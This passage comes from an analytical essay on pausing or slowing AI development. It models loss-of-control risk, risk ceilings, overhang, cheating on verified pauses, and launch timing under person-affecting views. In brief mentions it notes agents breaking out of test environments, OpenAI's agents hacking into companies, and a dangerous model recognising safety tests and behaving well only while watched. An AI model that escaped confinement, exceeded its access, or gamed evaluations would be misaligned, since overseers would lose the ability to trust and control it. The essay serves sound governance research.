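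AI that already exists could be dangerous during such a long wait. In the scenario, the first model to automate software engineering has a hazard of about 0.24 percent a month. If people ran it for those 29 years while safety improved at the slow rate, they would have about an 18 percent chance of losing control before anyone built a stronger model. Other dangers, at a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, would add only about a 3 percent chance of extinction. A delay of decades might therefore require people to switch off some of the AI they already have.

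### Learning first

Gan's strategy for limiting both the risk and length of a delay is called learn-then-replay. For the first 12 months, the developer stops improving AI and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows the original 18-month path to the final model, reaching it exactly a year late.

In the second stage, the developer can match its original pace with one eighth of its computing power instead of half, because computing power doubles every six months and so quadruples in a year. The other seven eighths goes to safety research. Customers get nothing until the end of month 30.

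This works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At 0.69, the first year adds 1.96 to safety knowledge and the following 18 months add 2.78. The total of 4.74 is one halving more than the minimum, because training a stronger model is also dangerous and doubles the hazard at full pace. The chance of losing control over the whole period is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent for developing at full speed with the assumed productivity. If safety research is as productive as assumed, learning first lowers the risk to 2 percent. If its productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 times the assumed level, Gan's results don't show whether any policy can limit both the risk and the length of the delay.

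Customers lose all of the value of AI services over the first two years and 13 percent of it over five years. If the regulator can be sure that research is as productive as assumed, another version needs only 7.5 months of learning. Customers then lose 4.1 percent of the value over five years, and an 8 percent risk remains.

Learning first also depends on early lessons applying to later models. If half of safety knowledge becomes useless as AI advances, research must be slightly more productive than assumed for the policy to work. The AI Futures Project prefers to slow down late, when smarter AI can help with the research. But in Gan's scenario, the models researchers study during a late pause are already dangerous, and three quarters of the risk at full speed comes in the last three months.

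Gan compares starting dates for a 12-month pause after AI has automated software engineering, with the computing power freed from capability research going to safety. If research productivity stays constant and all knowledge carries over, pausing at the start is best and reduces the risk from 75 to 15 percent. If productivity triples as AI advances and half of the knowledge fades, pausing after about nine months is best, with a risk of 27 percent compared with 30 percent for pausing at the start. So the case for waiting is fairly weak in this period, even under assumptions that favour it. The comparison doesn't cover earlier pauses.

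### How much depends on the guesses

All these figures rest on judgments, not measurements. The AI Futures Project gave its 75 percent "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how hard alignment is. It also supposed that a cap on risk, enforced by independent assessors, could reduce the 75 percent to about 40 while keeping the United States ahead of China. Gan calculates how productive safety research is by treating that whole arrangement as a 12-month pause at the start. Someone who thinks a year of research would achieve less should therefore expect the promises to fail more easily.

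Other forecasters give much lower risks, so Gan reruns the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent. The productivity thresholds stay at 0.57 and 0.69 because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion to the full-speed risk. At 25 percent, for instance, the ceiling becomes about 1 percent a month. A regulator might instead keep the original ceiling of 4.9 percent. The next table shows the formula's results in that case, with the other inputs unchanged.

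| Risk at full speed | Required cut in the final hazard | Minimum time for safety research | Productivity below which both promises can't hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 57-fold | 17.2 months | 0.57 |
| 25% | 12-fold | 10.5 months | 0.35 |
| 10% | 4.4-fold | 6.2 months | 0.21 |
| 5% | 2.1-fold | 3.2 months | 0.11 |

Someone who thinks AI is less dangerous can be more confident of getting the risk below a given ceiling on time. They lose that extra confidence if they also lower the ceiling in proportion to their estimate of the danger.

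The speed of AI progress affects the thresholds less. If the full-speed period lasts 36 months instead of 18, they fall to 0.50 and 0.59. But in that case, learning first makes customers wait until month 48, so they lose 43 percent of the services they would otherwise receive over five years.

### What gives way if safety research is weak

A ceiling fixes the monthly danger but not the length of the delay, and a rule about computing power does the reverse. Gan sets several rules so that each causes a 12-month delay if safety research is as productive as assumed. The table shows the chance of losing control at that productivity, and the results if research is only a quarter as productive.

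| Rule | Risk at assumed productivity | Delay at a quarter of it | Risk at a quarter of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | none | 75% |
| Fixed minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety | 16.4% | 12 months | 59.7% |
| 12-month pause, with research computing power moved to safety | 20.2% | 12 months | 54.5% |
| Only models at least 21 months old for AI research | 68.2% | 12 months | 87.1% |
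| Monthly ceiling, with developers slowing only when they reach it | 64.5% | 52 months | 95.1% |

The ceiling does worst when research is weak because developers spend years close to the maximum hazard. Even if they kept both promises, 30 months at 4.9 percent would carry a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project's own cap has the same weakness. Three companies each creating a 1 percent risk every month would reach a total risk of 40 percent in about 17 months and 97 percent in ten years. A monthly ceiling therefore needs a limit on total risk as well.

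How developers comply can matter more than the ceiling. With the same ceiling and deadline, and at the assumed productivity, the remaining risk is 64.5 percent if they slow down only once they reach the ceiling, but 2 percent if they learn first.

The table covers the case where people were right about the 75 percent and wrong only about how much safety research contributes. If the models are instead as dangerous as in the original scenario and research is half as productive, the risk at full speed is 93.5 percent. The ceiling then lowers the risk slightly, to 88.1 percent, but takes almost 33 months longer than full speed.

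If safety research achieves nothing, the minimum shares raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points because AI spends longer at each dangerous level, while a 12-month pause at the start lowers it by 4.7 points. Computing power accumulates during the pause, so AI passes through the later and more dangerous levels faster. This benefit could disappear if a sudden jump in capability is more dangerous than Gan assumes.

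A risk ceiling might also fail without anyone noticing. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Assessors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments while companies pressed them to approve new models. The official risk estimate could stay below the ceiling while the real risk rose far above it. Westover also warns that assessors might halt development for too long. As a stopgap, Westover would prefer a simpler rule, such as a ban on using models from the past six months for AI research.

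*Technology Speed Limits* (2026), by Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, shows, by Gan's summary, that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee across the ways people might learn about a technology's dangers. Gan's own analysis is about a different uncertainty, how quickly research can reduce the danger. Both uncertainties apply to superintelligence. An adaptive limit could slow AI further if results were discouraging, but it can't make safety research more productive. If the research stayed weak, the regulator would still have to choose between a longer delay and a higher risk.

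Amodei's delay of a year or two would probably end on time but leave much of the danger in place. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, in which case the delay would run past its time limit instead. The waiting period would last 60 to 90 days unless an agency extended it. If the United States paced AI development alone, it too would have to accept more risk rather than a longer delay, because China's progress limits how long the pacing can last. Larsen and Dean's cap on computing power would end after a year as planned, but they already expect that to be too short. The July statement sets neither a level of safety nor an end date, so weak research could not cause it to miss either.

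*Plan A* could keep its 2040 date only by accepting whatever risk remained. Lifland's priority is to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely, which suggests that the delay would extend past 2040 if necessary. Westover would also try for an international ban that lasts until a science of building powerful AI safely exists, with *Plan A* as a possible alternative. If that science never came, the ban would have no natural end. If no agreement could be reached, Westover would try to sabotage Chinese AI development to gain more time for safety.

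## What would a real slowdown do to the other dangers?

A real delay would consist of laws, inspections and threats, which could change the background hazard and the step risk as well as the launch date. The timing rule leaves out these effects because it treats a delay only as a choice of launch date.

In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* that a pause would make catastrophe more likely in three ways. Safety researchers would have only weak models to experiment on, capabilities would jump when the pause ended, and development would move underground or to countries with looser rules. Bostrom's 2026 paper has a longer list of side effects. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause later, when it would help more. An exemption for national security could push AI into secretive military projects. Even a failed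 campaign does harm if no disaster follows and the public stops listening to warnings, though Bostrom grants that it might also bring in money for safety research. He assigns no probabilities to these effects, so the list is more useful for checking a proposal than for estimating the harm.

Belrose's point about research is somewhat weaker now than it was in 2023. A pause then would have limited researchers to GPT-4, which Belrose thought was already about as well aligned as it could be. A pause today would leave them far stronger models to study, including agents that break out of test environments. They still couldn't study the next generation of models, which may have new problems.

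Belrose also expected alignment to go well. Developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which no parent or animal trainer can do to a brain, so Belrose argued that training should remove secret plans that don't help the model perform. A commenter replied that many tasks reward planning and gaining knowledge, which could lead a model to value power as a means to other goals, and that nobody can yet reliably distinguish a model that behaves well everywhere from one that behaves well only in training. The disagreement matters because if the step risk is small, a pause can't reduce it much, and even a minor side effect could outweigh the benefit.

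### AI that already exists

A ban on training stronger models would leave existing ones running. Some can already hack into companies, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, or give far more help with pandemic agents after cheap retraining, as Esvelt found. These dangers could grow during a pause even if nobody trained a new model. Belrose points out that cheaper chips let an existing model try many ideas, compare them and check its own work, making it more capable than it was at release.

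Bostrom thinks that more advanced AI could help counter new bioweapons and other threats. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Machine Intelligence Research Institute researchers presented in 2026, argues that AI able to attack critical computer systems will probably arrive before people have secured them all, if they ever do. It adds that an adequate defence against biological weapons may never be feasible.

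A pause could help with cyberattacks, because attackers would get no better models while defenders had time to fix the flaws that present models can find. It would help less with pathogens. But a somewhat stronger model would also help people who want to make pathogens, unless its developers controlled who could use it. Critics of delay hope that an aligned superintelligence would protect people, but several models more dangerous than today's may come before it.

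Under the timing rule, with the inputs used earlier, waiting is worthwhile at the start unless the background hazard reaches 1.25 percent a year. Ord's estimate is 0.09 percent, of which engineered pandemics make up about 0.034 percentage points. For engineered pandemics alone to raise the hazard to 1.25 percent, misuse of existing AI would have to make them about 35 times as dangerous as Ord thought.

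Loss of control over existing AI could get closer to that limit. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives a monthly hazard of 0.24 percent for the first model to automate software engineering, or about 2.9 percent a year. If a quarter of takeovers would kill everyone, as Greenblatt guesses, the extinction hazard is about 0.7 percent a year before counting any other danger. Safety research during the pause would reduce it.

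Pausing before such models exist avoids most of this hazard. The proposed agreement aims to stop before AI can automate AI research, because governments have to control the use of a model that is dangerous to run as well as its training, which takes more invasive measures. AI already accounts for much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, so it may be too late for a pause to come entirely before that point.

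### Handing the lead to someone else

Belrose doubts that every important country would join a pause, because each could gain enormously by refusing or cheating. If some stayed out, the least cautious researchers might move to companies there, and illegal laboratories in the pausing countries could rent foreign chips. The pause would also encourage other governments to invest, since it would give them a chance to overtake the countries that paused.

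According to the proposed agreement, a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

A lead can last somewhat longer than it first appears. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader. Let $G_0$ be the gap in capability when the leader stops, $a$ the speed of the follower's own research, and $\delta$ the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month. The gap $G$ then shrinks at a rate of $a + \delta G$, and the follower catches up after

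$$T^* = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G_0}{a}\right) \text{ months}.$$

Copying slows as less remains to copy. In Gan's scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. The 12 months is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, and Gan infers from it that copying initially provides 81 percent of the follower's progress. If better security halved the rate of copying, the follower would need almost three more months. Halving the growth of its research capacity, for instance by restricting its chips, would add only 1.3 months.

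What the leader does with this time matters a great deal. The next table gives the chance that either country's AI causes a catastrophic loss of control while the follower races at full speed. The middle column shows the chance if the first country to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field can end the danger from the other country's AI, and the last column shows the chance if it can't.

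| What the leader does | Risk if the first to finish can protect everyone | Risk if both programmes run to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Spends 5% of computing power on capability research and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Slows down only when it reaches a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |

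The last two policies reduce the risk from the leader's own AI but raise the total risk in the middle column. This is because they slow the leader when its models are already very dangerous, which gives the follower time to build equally dangerous ones. A pause at the start works much better, but most of its benefit disappears if the leader's AI can't protect anyone from the follower's.

Bostrom considers a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But that end point also limits the pause's value, because Bostrom thinks any lead is only a few months. He also thinks it is unclear who leads at present.

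A national pause might work better as a first step towards a treaty. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) suggest that the United States could stop first and use its lead to negotiate. (Peter Barnett is not the Matthew Barnett who warned of an indefinite pause.) Stopping would be a sacrifice, so it would show other governments that the United States took the danger seriously. They don't expect a purely national pause to be stable for long, and they think China would have to stop at the same time if the American lead is small or gone.

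### How large is the overhang?

During a pause, chips and methods can keep improving while companies are barred from using them to train stronger AI. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* measures this overhang by how much leading companies could quickly improve their systems if allowed. A pause leads to a sudden jump only if the restriction ends or fails abruptly and companies can then largely catch up with where they would have been without the pause.

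Belrose estimated how much hardware would contribute. Between 2006 and 2021, the performance per dollar of graphics chips, which most AI runs on, doubled every 2.5 years. If that continued, AI systems would run 16 times faster after a ten-year pause and 256 times faster after twenty years. Algorithms could matter more. The proposed agreement uses historical estimates that they make training three times more efficient each year. At that rate, training would become about 59,000 times more efficient in ten years, or nearly a million times when combined with better hardware.

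That figure is probably much too high for a pause that limits the size of training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses a paper that found that much of the apparent progress in algorithms came from methods whose advantage grows with the amount of computation. If companies couldn't scale up, those methods would bring much smaller gains. This makes it less likely that someone could secretly build dangerous AI with a few chips. The finding is less reassuring about the end of a pause, because once companies could scale up again, they would get the full benefit of any such methods they had found during it.

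The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 shows that developers can make progress with limited chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the model's final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, while a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. But DeepSeek's most effective innovations work best at large scale.

Companies could probably expand their training runs quickly after a pause. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that even if a company's total computing power grows more slowly, it can keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for a year or two by devoting a larger share of its computing power to training. A company coming out of a pause could do the same.

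Full catch-up still seems unlikely. AI Impacts points out that a very large training run would go better if the company had done one a tenth the size a year earlier. Companies would also lose revenue, investment and useful data during a pause, all of which speed up later progress. The size of the jump is hard to estimate from history. AI Impacts doubts that any close precedent exists, and *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* says we don't know whether growth after a pause would be extremely rapid.

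Slowing the growth of computing power itself should leave less of an overhang, because fewer chips would exist when the restriction ended. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of tasks that AI can complete, and finds that halving the growth rate of computing power would also halve the growth rate of task length. But the paper assumes that AI could not rapidly improve itself through better software alone, and it calls this assumption contestable.

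It is also unclear how dangerous a jump would be. In the 18-month takeoff from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the extra chips can make a pause worthwhile even if researchers learn nothing during it, but only if the pause starts before month 12.8. After that, the model that people keep running during the pause is too dangerous.

A jump could still make an early pause harmful if doubling the speed more than doubles the danger from training. Belrose expects nearly all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to come from sudden jumps. If each generation is only slightly stronger than the last, people can use well-tested AI to check its successor and correct mistakes. After a large jump, they might have only one chance to get it right. Bostrom adds that society would have missed the opportunity to get used to weaker AI first.

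Governments could raise the limit on training gradually instead of removing it all at once, or replace it with audits of large training runs, as AI Impacts recommends. Belrose replies that even then, the chips available for training would improve faster than they would have without a pause, and that pressure from advancing rivals would probably force governments to hurry. Governments could end a pause gradually much more easily if no rival were about to overtake them.

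### Can enforcement cause a war?

The proposed agreement would have to reach almost every country. A coalition led by the United States and China would find existing AI chips, track new ones and ban groups of more than 16 advanced chips outside monitored facilities. The agreement uses Nvidia's H100 as its standard chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to chips, and governments would interview researchers to check that they weren't working on banned methods. If a country tried to build superintelligence, members would use diplomacy and sanctions against it, and could then take stronger action to disrupt its work.

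The four researchers admit that their proposal has several drawbacks. The agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, could reveal sensitive information to inspectors, and would create powers that a government could abuse. It would also leave chips in place, so a country that broke the agreement might build superintelligence before others could respond. Scrapping the chips and the factories that make them might lengthen the time needed to build it to a decade or more, but would end many safe uses of AI. They chose the more permissive version, which relies on strong verification and a willingness to enforce the agreement.

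Belrose fears that countries that join a pause would be tempted to attack those that don't, and quotes Yudkowsky's advice to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. Bostrom writes that governments may cheat or accuse each other of cheating, and that an economic slump caused by the pause may make conflict more likely.

A nuclear war over AI would be terrible, but it would add fairly little to the risk of extinction. The superforecasters' figures imply that about one nuclear catastrophe in 54 would kill everyone. If enforcement raised the chance of such a catastrophe by 10 percentage points, it would add about 0.2 points to the risk of extinction. The indirect effect could be larger, because a war would probably end cooperation on safety and might restart the race.

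Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher use their own judgment to rate the risks of a halt and three alternatives. They think a coordinated halt would carry a low risk of loss of control, misuse and war, and a medium risk of permanently bad government. They see a high risk of war if the American government races for dominance, or if countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage. If private companies keep developing AI with little regulation, Barnett and Scher see a medium risk of war but high risks of misuse and loss of control.

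The low rating for war depends on countries agreeing to the halt, because a halt that a coalition imposed by force would be closer to the sabotage scenario. Peter Barnett and Scher concede that a halt would be hard to implement, would delay the benefits of AI and isn't a complete strategy. They ask governments to build an "Off Switch" now, meaning the laws, institutions and technical tools for a halt, even if leaders don't yet want to use it. They think a treaty that applies the same rules to everyone is less likely to lead to tyranny than a halt imposed by whichever country wins the race.

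### How long could a verified pause hold?

Gan finds that a pause can become harder to maintain even if everyone obeys it. Suppose a leader and a follower both stop advancing AI but continue safety research. The gap between their best models stays the same, while their computing power doubles every six months. If the follower secretly resumes on the first day, it reaches the leader's level in 12 months. If it resumes after one year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover the cheating and respond.

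To work out when the agreement fails, Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1.0 for an open race. A country caught in time ends up in the race. If inspectors would uncover cheating at an average rate of $m$ times a month and the other country has $w$ months to respond, the cheat goes undiscovered with probability $e^{-mw}$. Obeying is at least as good as cheating if

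$$2.5 \ge 1.0\,(1 - e^{-mw}) + 3.2\,e^{-mw}, \qquad \text{which requires} \qquad mw \ge \ln\frac{2.2}{1.5} \approx 0.383.$$

Inspectors therefore need only a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time. But as the time to respond, $w$, shrinks, the level of monitoring, $m$, has to grow. Monitoring costs each country $27m$, and neither will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race, so $m$ can't exceed about 0.056. At that level, the countries need at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.9 months, to respond. The follower's catch-up time falls below that after 18.9 months, so the agreement is no longer worth its cost.

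| Change to the scenario | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Countries verify that both do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader but is six months behind | never holds |
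| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead would be decisive | 12.4 |

If the first country to finish can protect everyone, a joint pause quickly lowers the chance of catastrophe, from 80 percent in a race to 27 percent after 12 months and 7 percent after 24. An agreement that failed after 18.9 months could therefore still have achieved most of what a longer one would. If the first country can't protect everyone, the risk is still 79 percent even after a 24-month pause.

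Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the 18.9 months is not a forecast. The calculation also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes the frozen models. In the same scenario, a leader that waited out a 36-month pause while the follower cheated from the start would still finish first, at month 39.6. Cheating is worthwhile only if a temporary lead is valuable, perhaps for military use.

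The payoffs also assume that governments put the risk of a race below the scenario's 80 percent. If they accepted that figure, the leader would at first prefer to stay paused even after discovering cheating, so its threat to restart wouldn't deter anyone. Safety research would make the threat believable after 6.1 months, but the agreement could then hold only until month 10.4.

These results challenge *Plan A*, in which the joint pause lasts from 2035 to 2040. Gan thinks a five-year pause would need cheap monitoring, quick responses and verified safety research, but doesn't conclude that it is impossible. The countries could also limit chip production. In the model, the response time shrinks because research capacity keeps growing, so an effective cap on that growth would stop the response time from shrinking further.

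### Which effects count against every delay?

Any halt to developing stronger AI exposes people to present models and other background dangers for longer, and prevents safety researchers from studying the next generation of models. No treaty can avoid these drawbacks, but a shorter halt reduces both. Halting before AI can automate its own development also avoids much of the danger from existing AI, though it leaves researchers with less to study.

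Most of the other effects depend on how a government designs the slowdown. It can refuse to exempt military projects, restrict the use of dangerous models as well as the training of new ones, and raise limits gradually. It can also avoid slowing only its own companies when their models are already very dangerous. A national pause needs to be short enough that a less careful rival doesn't overtake the country.

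Fixing one problem can worsen another. Limits on chips and research reduce the overhang and give countries more time to respond to cheating, but they require more inspections and give governments more power. A voluntary pause by the leading company avoids most of the inspections and added government power, but it may last only a few months.

Belrose would say that governments won't manage such a careful design. Suppose a well-run ten-year delay lowers the total risk of extinction from 20 to 13 percent, as in the earlier example, and a badly run one raises it to 30 percent. Attempting the delay then lowers the risk only if the chance of a bad one is below about 41 percent. The 30 percent is invented, and nobody has a good estimate of how dangerous a badly run delay would be or how likely one is.

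## Does the answer change if only people now alive count?

It can change completely. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist anyway. Extinction is still terrible on this view because it kills everyone alive, but the loss of future generations doesn't make it worse. Someone who holds this view can favour speed without believing that delay makes extinction more likely, because people a superintelligence could have saved would die during the delay.

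At the present rate of 170,000 deaths a day, more than 600 million people would die during a ten-year delay, even if there were no risk of extinction. Bostrom's 2026 paper works out what this implies for the best launch date. It leaves the impersonal perspective, which also counts everyone who might live in the future, for later work.

### Where the 97 percent comes from

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence cured ageing, people might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, and could then expect another 1,400 years. If a launch would kill everyone with probability $x$, it raises average life expectancy whenever

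$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40, \qquad \text{which requires} \qquad x < 1 - \frac{40}{1400} \approx 97\%.$$

Most of this depends on curing ageing. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the threshold would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life after the launch was also twice as good.

The calculation shows only that a small chance of an enormous gain can raise an average, not that anyone should accept a 97 percent risk of death. Many people would refuse such a bet. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, so it gives no reason to prefer a dangerous launch today to a safer one in ten years.

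### Waiting for a safer launch

Bostrom next lets the launch risk fall over time. The best delay balances safety progress against the death rate of people now alive, much as Binder's rule balances it against the background hazard. Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate before a launch and $m_1$ the rate after a successful one. If today's launch risk is $p_0$ and it falls at a rate of $r$, the best delay is

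$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{p_0\,(m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1},$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Bostrom sets $m_0$ at 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year, and $m_1$ at 1/1400. The formula then gives these delays:

| Launch risk today | Safety progress of 1% a year | 5% a year | 20% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | none | 7 months |
| 20% | none | none | 3.2 years | 2.6 years |
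| 50% | none | 8.8 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 18.0 years | 9.4 years | 4.6 years |

Long delays make sense only if launching superintelligence is very dangerous and safety progress is fairly slow, but not so slow that many of the people alive today die before it achieves much.

If the launch risk is 20 percent, safety progress is 5 percent a year, and the background risk of extinction is 0.1 percent a year, someone trying to prevent extinction should wait about 46 years before launching superintelligence. Under Bostrom's formula, which counts only people now alive, it is best to launch at once. Waiting would help people now alive only if safety progress exceeded about 9 percent a year, but it would lower the risk of extinction if progress exceeded 0.4 percent a year.

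But the assumed death rate is too high for the near future. A rate of 2.5 percent would mean about 550,000 deaths a day, more than three times the real number. Bostrom's model gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, whereas most people now alive are young or middle-aged and will probably die decades from now. At the real rate of about 0.76 percent a year, the formula gives a best delay of about ten years in the same example. The true best delay would be somewhat shorter because the death rate rises as today's population ages. So even someone who cares only about people now alive has a stronger reason to wait than the table suggests.

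### How people value extra years

People may care less about benefits in the distant future. If they discount the future by 3 percent a year, centuries of extra life lose much of their value. With a launch risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 5 percent, this discounting raises the best delay from 8.8 to 15.3 years.

If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the delay falls to 5.7 years. Making that future even better has a limited effect. Even if it were infinitely good, people should wait when the launch risk is above about 52 percent, because they want the best chance of reaching it.

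Extra years may also be worth less to someone who already expects many. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. Bostrom uses estimates from health economics in which twice as many years are worth only about 1.7 times as much. Using these estimates raises the best delay in the example from 5.7 to about 9 years.

The best launch date differs among people now alive. Without discounting or any change in the quality of life, a person who expects to live only ten more years should want an immediate launch at a 50 percent risk, while one who expects another 60 should want to wait about 15 years. Bostrom argues that society should therefore launch sooner if it gives extra weight to the worst off, since they include the old and the sick. He also considers the view that a person who has reached about 70 has had a full life, which would favour a longer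 delay because the young would have more to lose. But he suspects that extra years after 70 seem less valuable mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

### Moving fast, then pausing

Safety progress is unlikely to be steady. Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. In Phase 1, nobody can yet build a sufficiently capable system, so safety researchers have to study weaker ones. Phase 2 begins when developers could deploy such a system but choose to wait. Researchers can then test the real system and use it to help with their work, so he expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, followed by about a year of fast progress. Once the easiest problems are solved, he expects progress to return to roughly its earlier pace for several years and then become very slow.

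A short pause at the start of Phase 2 needs only a small reduction in risk to justify it. At Bostrom's death rate, about 0.6 percent of people die during a three-month pause. If the launch risk is 20 percent, lowering it by about half a percentage point improves the survivors' prospects enough to justify those deaths. Years later, the risk might be 10 percent and falling by only 2 percent of its value each year. Another year of delay would then remove 0.2 points of risk, but it would have to remove more than 2 points to justify the deaths during that year.

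In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lasts months or a few years. Hurrying through Phase 1 can also be worthwhile, because the period of rapid safety progress then starts sooner. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case where Phase 1 would normally take five years, the best plan is to launch after 1.3 years.

This advice depends on developers learning a lot from the finished system and being able to stop once they have it. They could learn much less from a system that hides its intentions. A close race could also make them unwilling to pause, and then hurrying through Phase 1 would only have made the dangerous launch happen sooner.

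The death rate could also change around the time a capable system appears. The best pause would be shorter if nearly finished systems spread bioweapons or helped start wars, and longer if medicine improved. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, they could wait 50 years with about the same risk of dying as they now face in less than ten.

Bostrom's last model includes safety tests. It starts with seven equally likely levels of launch risk, from 1 to 99 percent, and runs a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. The average risk falls from 50 percent at the start to 40 percent by the first test. A pass then lowers the estimate to about 24 percent, and a failure raises it to about 64. Developers should therefore choose a rule for responding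 to the evidence instead of fixing a launch date. The model assumes, though, that a dangerous system can't recognise a test and behave well until it's over.

### One delay, two rankings

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) counts future people and reaches a very different conclusion, that cutting existential risk by one percentage point could justify a delay of 10 million years. If about 10 billion humans could live around an average star, each second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a delay of 10 million years would lose only about 1 percent of a billion-year future.

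Bostrom already noted in the paper that the conclusion changes if only people who exist or will exist anyway count. These people need humanity to survive, but they also need to live long enough to benefit. So he wrote that a utilitarian with this view should put more emphasis on speed and weigh deaths from old age against the risk of extinction. The 2026 models are much more detailed versions of that idea.

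Suppose a 20-year delay would halve the launch risk from 20 to 10 percent, and the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year.

| | Launch now | Launch in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk of extinction | 20% | 11.8% |
| Average remaining life of people now alive, in Bostrom's model | 1,120 years | 780 years |

The delay is clearly better for preventing extinction and for future generations. It's worse for people now alive because, in Bostrom's model, about 39 percent of them die before the later launch. With today's actual death rate, they would live about 1,100 years on average with the later launch, nearly as long as with the earlier one, so the delay would still be worse for them but only slightly.

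### How much risk is prosperity worth?

Delay also postpones economic benefits. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), the economist Chad Jones asks how much extinction risk would be worth accepting to get them. His models include future generations but give them less weight the later they live, so the models aren't strictly person-affecting.

In the simplest model, running an advanced AI for another year raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. Under these assumptions, society should keep running the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is now worth about $250,000, or roughly six times average consumption, and this ratio rises as people get richer.

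How long society should run the AI depends on risk aversion, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, and society should run the AI for 40 years, which would make it 55 times richer but carry a 33 percent risk of extinction. At a risk aversion of 2, society should stop after 4.5 years, with a 4 percent risk. If the yearly risk were 2 percent instead of 1 percent, society should never start the AI at either level of risk aversion.

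In another of Jones's models, society makes a single choice about whether to adopt the AI, and all the risk comes at once. Growth rises from 2 to 10 percent a year, and in one version the death rate also halves. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study a similar choice in which growth rises from 1.75 to 30 percent. Here is the highest risk that each model accepts:

| Risk aversion | Jones, faster growth | Jones, faster growth and half the death rate | Growiec and Prettner, faster growth |
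|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 45% |
| 1.5 | – | – | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | – |

When risk aversion is above 1, consumption can provide only a limited amount of welfare, so even infinite wealth isn't worth a large risk of death. The benefit of living longer isn't limited in this way, so at a risk aversion of 2, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 4.9 to 29 percent. As in Bostrom's models, it is mainly the hope of a much longer life that justifies a dangerous launch.

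Growiec and Prettner prefer a risk aversion of 1.5, which they consider realistic. Even with a risk aversion of 1, they find that society should give up 87.5 percent of its consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

Growiec and Prettner's smallest figures for acceptable risk also depend on how they define subsistence, the level of consumption at which life has no value in their model. Their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that amount, so at a risk aversion of 2, people already have nearly all the welfare consumption can provide. Jones notes that Americans live about 50 times better than people in the poorest countries. If current consumption were only 50 times subsistence, the acceptable risk in Growiec and Prettner's model would be 68 percent at a risk aversion of 1,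 9 percent at 1.5 and 1 percent at 2. It would still depend heavily on risk aversion, but it would no longer be close to zero.

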